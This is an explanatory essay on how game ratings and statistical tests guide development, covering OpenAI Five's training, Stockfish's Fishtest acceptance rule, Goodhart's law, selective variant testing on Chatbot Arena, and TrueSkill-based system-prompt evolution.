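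The preference also turned out to be right for Dota 2. In 2018, OpenAI wrote that researchers, including its own, had generally believed that games this long would require fundamentally new methods. But the existing methods kept improving as the team scaled them up. A rising measure is a good reason to postpone a search for new methods, and here it would have saved the team an unnecessary one. The agents did need an enormous amount of practice. After the match against OG, OpenAI said it had reached world-class play without hitting any fundamental limit, but that so much experience could be impractical to collect outside a game or simulation.

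Continuing to train one agent was appealing because the game or the code changed every week or two, and training Rerun from scratch took two months. Berner and colleagues estimate that restarting after each of about twenty major changes would have stretched the project from 10 months to 40. During each restart, a curve of the best agent's rating would have stayed flat for weeks. Surgery on the trained network avoided these restarts and meant the team always had a strong agent for testing new ideas.

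However, the agent accumulated parts that nobody had shown to be useful, because surgery made it easy to add to the network but hard to remove anything. Some of its inputs dated from the one-on-one game and were probably obsolete, but the team never tested this.

The network still contained 128 numbers left over from an abandoned experiment with team spirit. While debugging a failed surgery, a team member set them all to zero, and the modified agent won about 55% of its games against the original. With OpenAI's β, that is a gain of about 0.7 rating points, or half a day of training at the average pace. Changing the same numbers in random directions always made the agent worse, and Berner and colleagues don't know why setting them to zero helped.

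OpenAI's team monitored the rating but didn't train the agent on it. Their explanation is that training missed the improvement because it maximised the agent's reward rather than its win rate, and the reward was about the same with the numbers set to zero.

### Faults that the scoreboard missed

In June 2018, OpenAI compared the code that had beaten amateur teams with the same code after fixing a number of bugs. One bug heavily penalized the agent whenever a hero reached level 25, which players normally try to do. Others caused rare crashes during training. The team concluded that an agent can beat good humans "while still hiding serious bugs".

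A rising rating is weak evidence that the code is correct. If every agent version trains with the same bug, each can still beat the one before, so the rating keeps rising. The agents improve less than they would have without the bug, but the team can't see that without a second run to compare.

Brockman said he didn't mind bugs that made a program crash, because people notice them, but he worried about bugs that made it 10% worse. At OpenAI Five's average pace, a bug that slowed learning by 10% would lower the rating gain by about 0.14 TrueSkill points a day. After ten days the gap would be 1.4 points, still less than the typical difference between two identical runs. According to Sidor, the team found such bugs mainly by reading the code. The team even gave up some good engineering habits to keep the code short, so that there were fewer lines to get wrong.

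Missing information is equally hard to detect from ratings. A human player can see when an opponent is teleporting away, but the team realised in August 2017 that it had never given its agent this information. As with Pajkatt's magic wand, the other agents in the pool presumably lacked it too.

People found many of these faults by watching games. One team member, a well-known competitive programmer, spent much of his time working out why the agent behaved oddly in particular situations. The cause was often how the system represented some feature of the game, and changing the representation changed the behaviour.

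Human opponents exposed other weaknesses, which twice led OpenAI to change how it trained the agent. The first agent, in March 2017, could beat other programs but became confused against people. OpenAI began to vary the units' health, speed and other properties at random during training, and the agent started to beat humans. Later, when a test player was beating the agent consistently, the team increased the random variation and the player began to lose.

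Researchers who watch their agents play can still choose the wrong remedy. The team noticed that the five heroes tended to stay together in one lane, one of the three paths between the bases, and so gave up the resources in the other two. It therefore assigned heroes to lanes at random and penalised them for leaving. A later experiment compared the ratings of agents trained with and without this rule and found little benefit, so the rule was probably unnecessary.

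Ratings also helped the team spot a problem while training Rerun. When its heroes started using an item called Divine Rapier, both the reward and the rating fell. When the team repeated the experiment without the item, the rating kept rising. The Rapier drops to the ground when its owner dies, and an enemy can pick it up. Berner and colleagues suspect this made rewards too erratic for the agent to learn from.

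### How Stockfish tests a change

The developers of the chess program Stockfish use a formal rule based on game results to decide which changes to accept. Contributors submit each change to Fishtest, which plays the new version against the current one on volunteers' computers. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* describes the method as a form of sequential probability ratio test, which checks the evidence as games come in and stops once it is strong enough.

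The test compares two hypotheses. In the first round, they are that the patch adds 0 Elo points and that it adds 2. As results arrive, Fishtest calculates the log-likelihood ratio:

$$\text{LLR} = \ln\frac{P(\text{results if the gain is } 2)}{P(\text{results if the gain is } 0)}$$

The patch passes if the log-likelihood ratio reaches 2.94, the natural logarithm of 19, and fails if it reaches −2.94. It therefore passes when the results are 19 times as probable under a gain of 2 as under a gain of 0. A patch worth exactly 0 has a 5% chance of passing, and one worth exactly 2 has a 5% chance of failing. Tests with clear results end quickly, which leaves more computing time for close ones.

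Fishtest plays its games in pairs and scores each pair as a unit, from two losses to two wins. This accounts for openings that favour one side and reduces the number of games needed. The points are "normalized Elo", a version of Elo adjusted so that the expected length of a test doesn't depend on how often the programs draw. Fishtest separately checks for volunteers' computers with suspicious results.

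A patch that passes the first round, with 10 seconds per player plus a tenth of a second per move, goes on to a second with six times as much thinking time. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, the second round compares gains of 0.5 and 2.5. *Fishtest Mathematics* treats the ratio as a random walk, which gives a simple formula for the chance that a patch with true gain x passes a test with bounds a and b:

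$$P(\text{pass}) \approx \frac{1}{1+19^{(a+b-2x)/(b-a)}}$$

The table applies it to both rounds, assuming that the gain is the same at both speeds.

| True gain | Passes the short round | Passes the long round | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.2% | 0.06% |
| 1 | 50% | 19% | 9% |
| 2 | 95% | 81% | 77% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 98.8% | 98.5% |

Fishtest would accept about six of every ten thousand useless patches. Leela Zero's promotion rule let through about one in 39 networks that were no better than the current best. But Fishtest also rejects about nine in ten patches worth one point, so the project gives up many small improvements to keep out useless code.

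Testing a small change can take a very large number of games. A Stockfish patch from May 2025, reposted in the forum thread *Stockfish*, adjusted one penalty in the program's search. It passed after 31,648 short games and 177,720 long ones, with 45,524 wins and 44,920 losses in the long games, for an estimated gain of 1.18 Elo points. OpenAI's 750 games per version had a standard error equivalent to about 13 Elo points, so it could not have detected a gain this small on its scoreboard.

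### What contributors propose

The acceptance rule affects what people submit. Stockfish's contributor guide, *Creating my first test*, asks for one idea per test and the smallest possible version of each. It calls a patch that adds ten or more lines a "hippopotamus" and advises against such patches. A change to a few constants is easy to write and test, while a large redesign takes much longer and may well fail for an incidental reason.

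Contributors can also try for another chance by combining patches that narrowly failed. Two such patches might pass together, either because their small gains add up or by luck. Stockfish allows these combinations but limits them to two trivial patches, and it requires a new idea to pass by itself.

To limit the kind of clutter that OpenAI Five accumulated, the project lets contributors propose removing code. These patches face an easier test, with bounds of −1.75 and 0.25. By the formula above, a removal that doesn't affect strength passes each round about 90% of the time. One that lowers the rating by 0.75 points passes half the time, so the project knowingly risks small losses in strength to keep the code simpler. In one example from the guide, the project ran 91,232 long games before accepting the removal of a minor term from the program's evaluation of positions.

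The maintainers may reject a patch that passes the test if it adds too much complexity for its benefit. They also judge changes that only tidy the code, which the guide calls very important for long-term quality although they add no Elo. A contributor whose tidying is rejected is told to move on to the "next Elo-winning idea", which suggests that the project values Elo gains most.

In the forum discussion *sprt and margin of error*, Linscott says Fishtest's settings are "optimized for measuring small improvements" and that someone expecting a gain of 60 or 70 points would probably choose different ones. Developers of weaker programs, for which large gains are easier to find, use wider bounds.

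Stockfish's biggest recent gain came with a neural network, not from a series of small patches. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) lists the reported gains for each release. Versions 9, 10 and 11 each gained about 45 to 50 Elo points, while version 12, with its neural network, gained about 130. By the formula in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a 50-point gain is equivalent to making the program about 1.4 times as efficient, and a 130-point gain to making it about 2.5 times as efficient.

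The network technique, NNUE, was first developed for shogi, or Japanese chess. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* credits people from "various communities" and says that Fishtest needed changes to accommodate it. A half-finished version that played worse than the existing program would have failed Fishtest's ordinary test, so it probably helped that the early work happened elsewhere.

Stockfish adopted the technique once it worked and game results made its value obvious, so the test didn't necessarily hold the project back. Three releases' worth of small patches also gained more than NNUE did. A strict test seems good for choosing among ideas that already work, but a project that relies on one may need another place to develop ideas that don't work yet.

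### Goodhart's law and surrogation

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it to control the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Nobody has to cheat for this to happen. Suppose a team chooses among training ideas by measured rating gain, and each measurement is the true effect plus random error. If both follow bell curves centred on zero, with variances v_S for the true effects and v_E for the errors, then the expected true effect of an idea with measured gain m is:

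$$E[\text{true effect}] = m \times \frac{v_S}{v_S+v_E}$$

Identical OpenAI runs differed by about 2 points, so a comparison between two single runs has an error variance of about 2² + 2² = 8. If the true effects of ideas have a standard deviation of 1 point, an idea that appears to add 5 points has an expected effect of about 5 × 1/9, or 0.6. With five runs of each method, the error variance falls to 1.6 and the expected effect rises to 1.9. A rating that records general progress well may therefore still exaggerate the effects of the ideas that look best.

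People can also lose sight of what a measure stands for, which accounting researchers call surrogation. For example, a manager whose firm tracks customer satisfaction with a survey may start to treat the survey score as the goal. Choi, Hecht and Tayler tested this in experiments where participants acted as managers. In *Lost in Translation* (2012), they found more surrogation when pay depended on one measure of a strategy than when it depended on several. In a 2013 study, they found less surrogation among people who had helped to choose the strategy.

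OpenAI's team tracked its progress with a single number, which is riskier according to the first study. But the team had chosen its own goal, and a public match against professionals helped it stay focused on that goal. Its doubts before the 2017 match also suggest that it never confused the rating with the goal.

### Selective entries on a public leaderboard

Outsiders who compete for a rank have more reason to exploit a measure than a team that uses it for its own information. For example, *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a chatbot ranking, before it released its Llama 4 models. In the paper's simulation, a developer with the weaker of two model families can finish first by entering many variants and publishing the best, if the developer of the stronger family enters only one.

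LMArena, the organisation that ran the ranking, objected to the simulation. It compared the argument to calling a basketball player's record shooting percentage unfair because the average player's is lower. It argued that some variants really are better, and that a developer who releases the best one deserves its score. LMArena also said that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases, so developers can't simply report the highest score they saw in testing.

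The simulated gain of about 50 points from 20 variants implies that their scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points. LMArena's objection holds if the variants really differ, but if the spread comes from luck in the voting, the winner's advantage disappears in new votes.

Even a real advantage on the leaderboard may not be one users want. A developer who tests dozens of variants on Chatbot Arena learns what its voters like, perhaps including longer or friendlier answers, and can release the variant they like best. New votes from similar voters would confirm its score. The practice also favors developers who can test more variants, which the reply about shooting percentages doesn't address.

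### When the rating makes the choice

In some systems, game results guide the search directly, with no person deciding what to try next. Stockfish's developers tune constants in this way. Fishtest plays a short match between a slightly higher and a slightly lower value, then moves the constant towards the value that won more games:

$$\text{new value} = \text{old value} + c \times r \times (\text{wins} - \text{losses})$$

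Here c is how far the test raises and lowers the constant, and r controls the step size. Both shrink during tuning, so the value settles. The tuned value still has to pass the usual tests before it enters the program.

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, use TrueSkill to choose system prompts, the standing instructions that a language model receives before a task. Their method trains the model and improves the prompts at the same time:

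1. It picks several prompts from a growing collection and has the model attempt the same problems with each.
2. It adjusts the model's network according to how well the attempts did.
3. It ranks the prompts by their average reward and updates their TrueSkill ratings as if they had played a game with several players.
4. A language model studies the attempts made with the best prompt of that round and writes an edited version. The new prompt starts with its parent's μ and a larger σ.

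Within a round, all the prompts are tested on the same problems with the same model, so their ranking is meaningful. Average reward alone would be a poor way to compare prompts from different rounds, because the problems change and the model keeps improving. TrueSkill combines the rankings from different rounds into one scale.

The method picks prompts according to μ + λσ, where λ sets how much weight to give uncertainty. Xbox Live's public rankings used μ − 3σ, which favours players with long records. For exploration, it makes sense to favour prompts with short records instead. With λ = 1, a new prompt with μ = 25 and σ = 8 scores 33, while an established one with μ = 28 and σ = 2 scores 30, so the method is more likely to try the new one. Under μ − 3σ, the new prompt would score 1 and the established one 22.

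A rating used like this can't also measure success. The ratings compare prompts with each other, so they could stay the same even if the model became better at using all of them. A prompt's rating could also rise because the prompt suits the training problems in particular. Zhang and colleagues therefore report results on problems not used in training. In one experiment, the model trained on questions from a mathematics competition and then took a harder test. It solved 38.8% of the problems after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 45.1% when the method also evolved the prompts.
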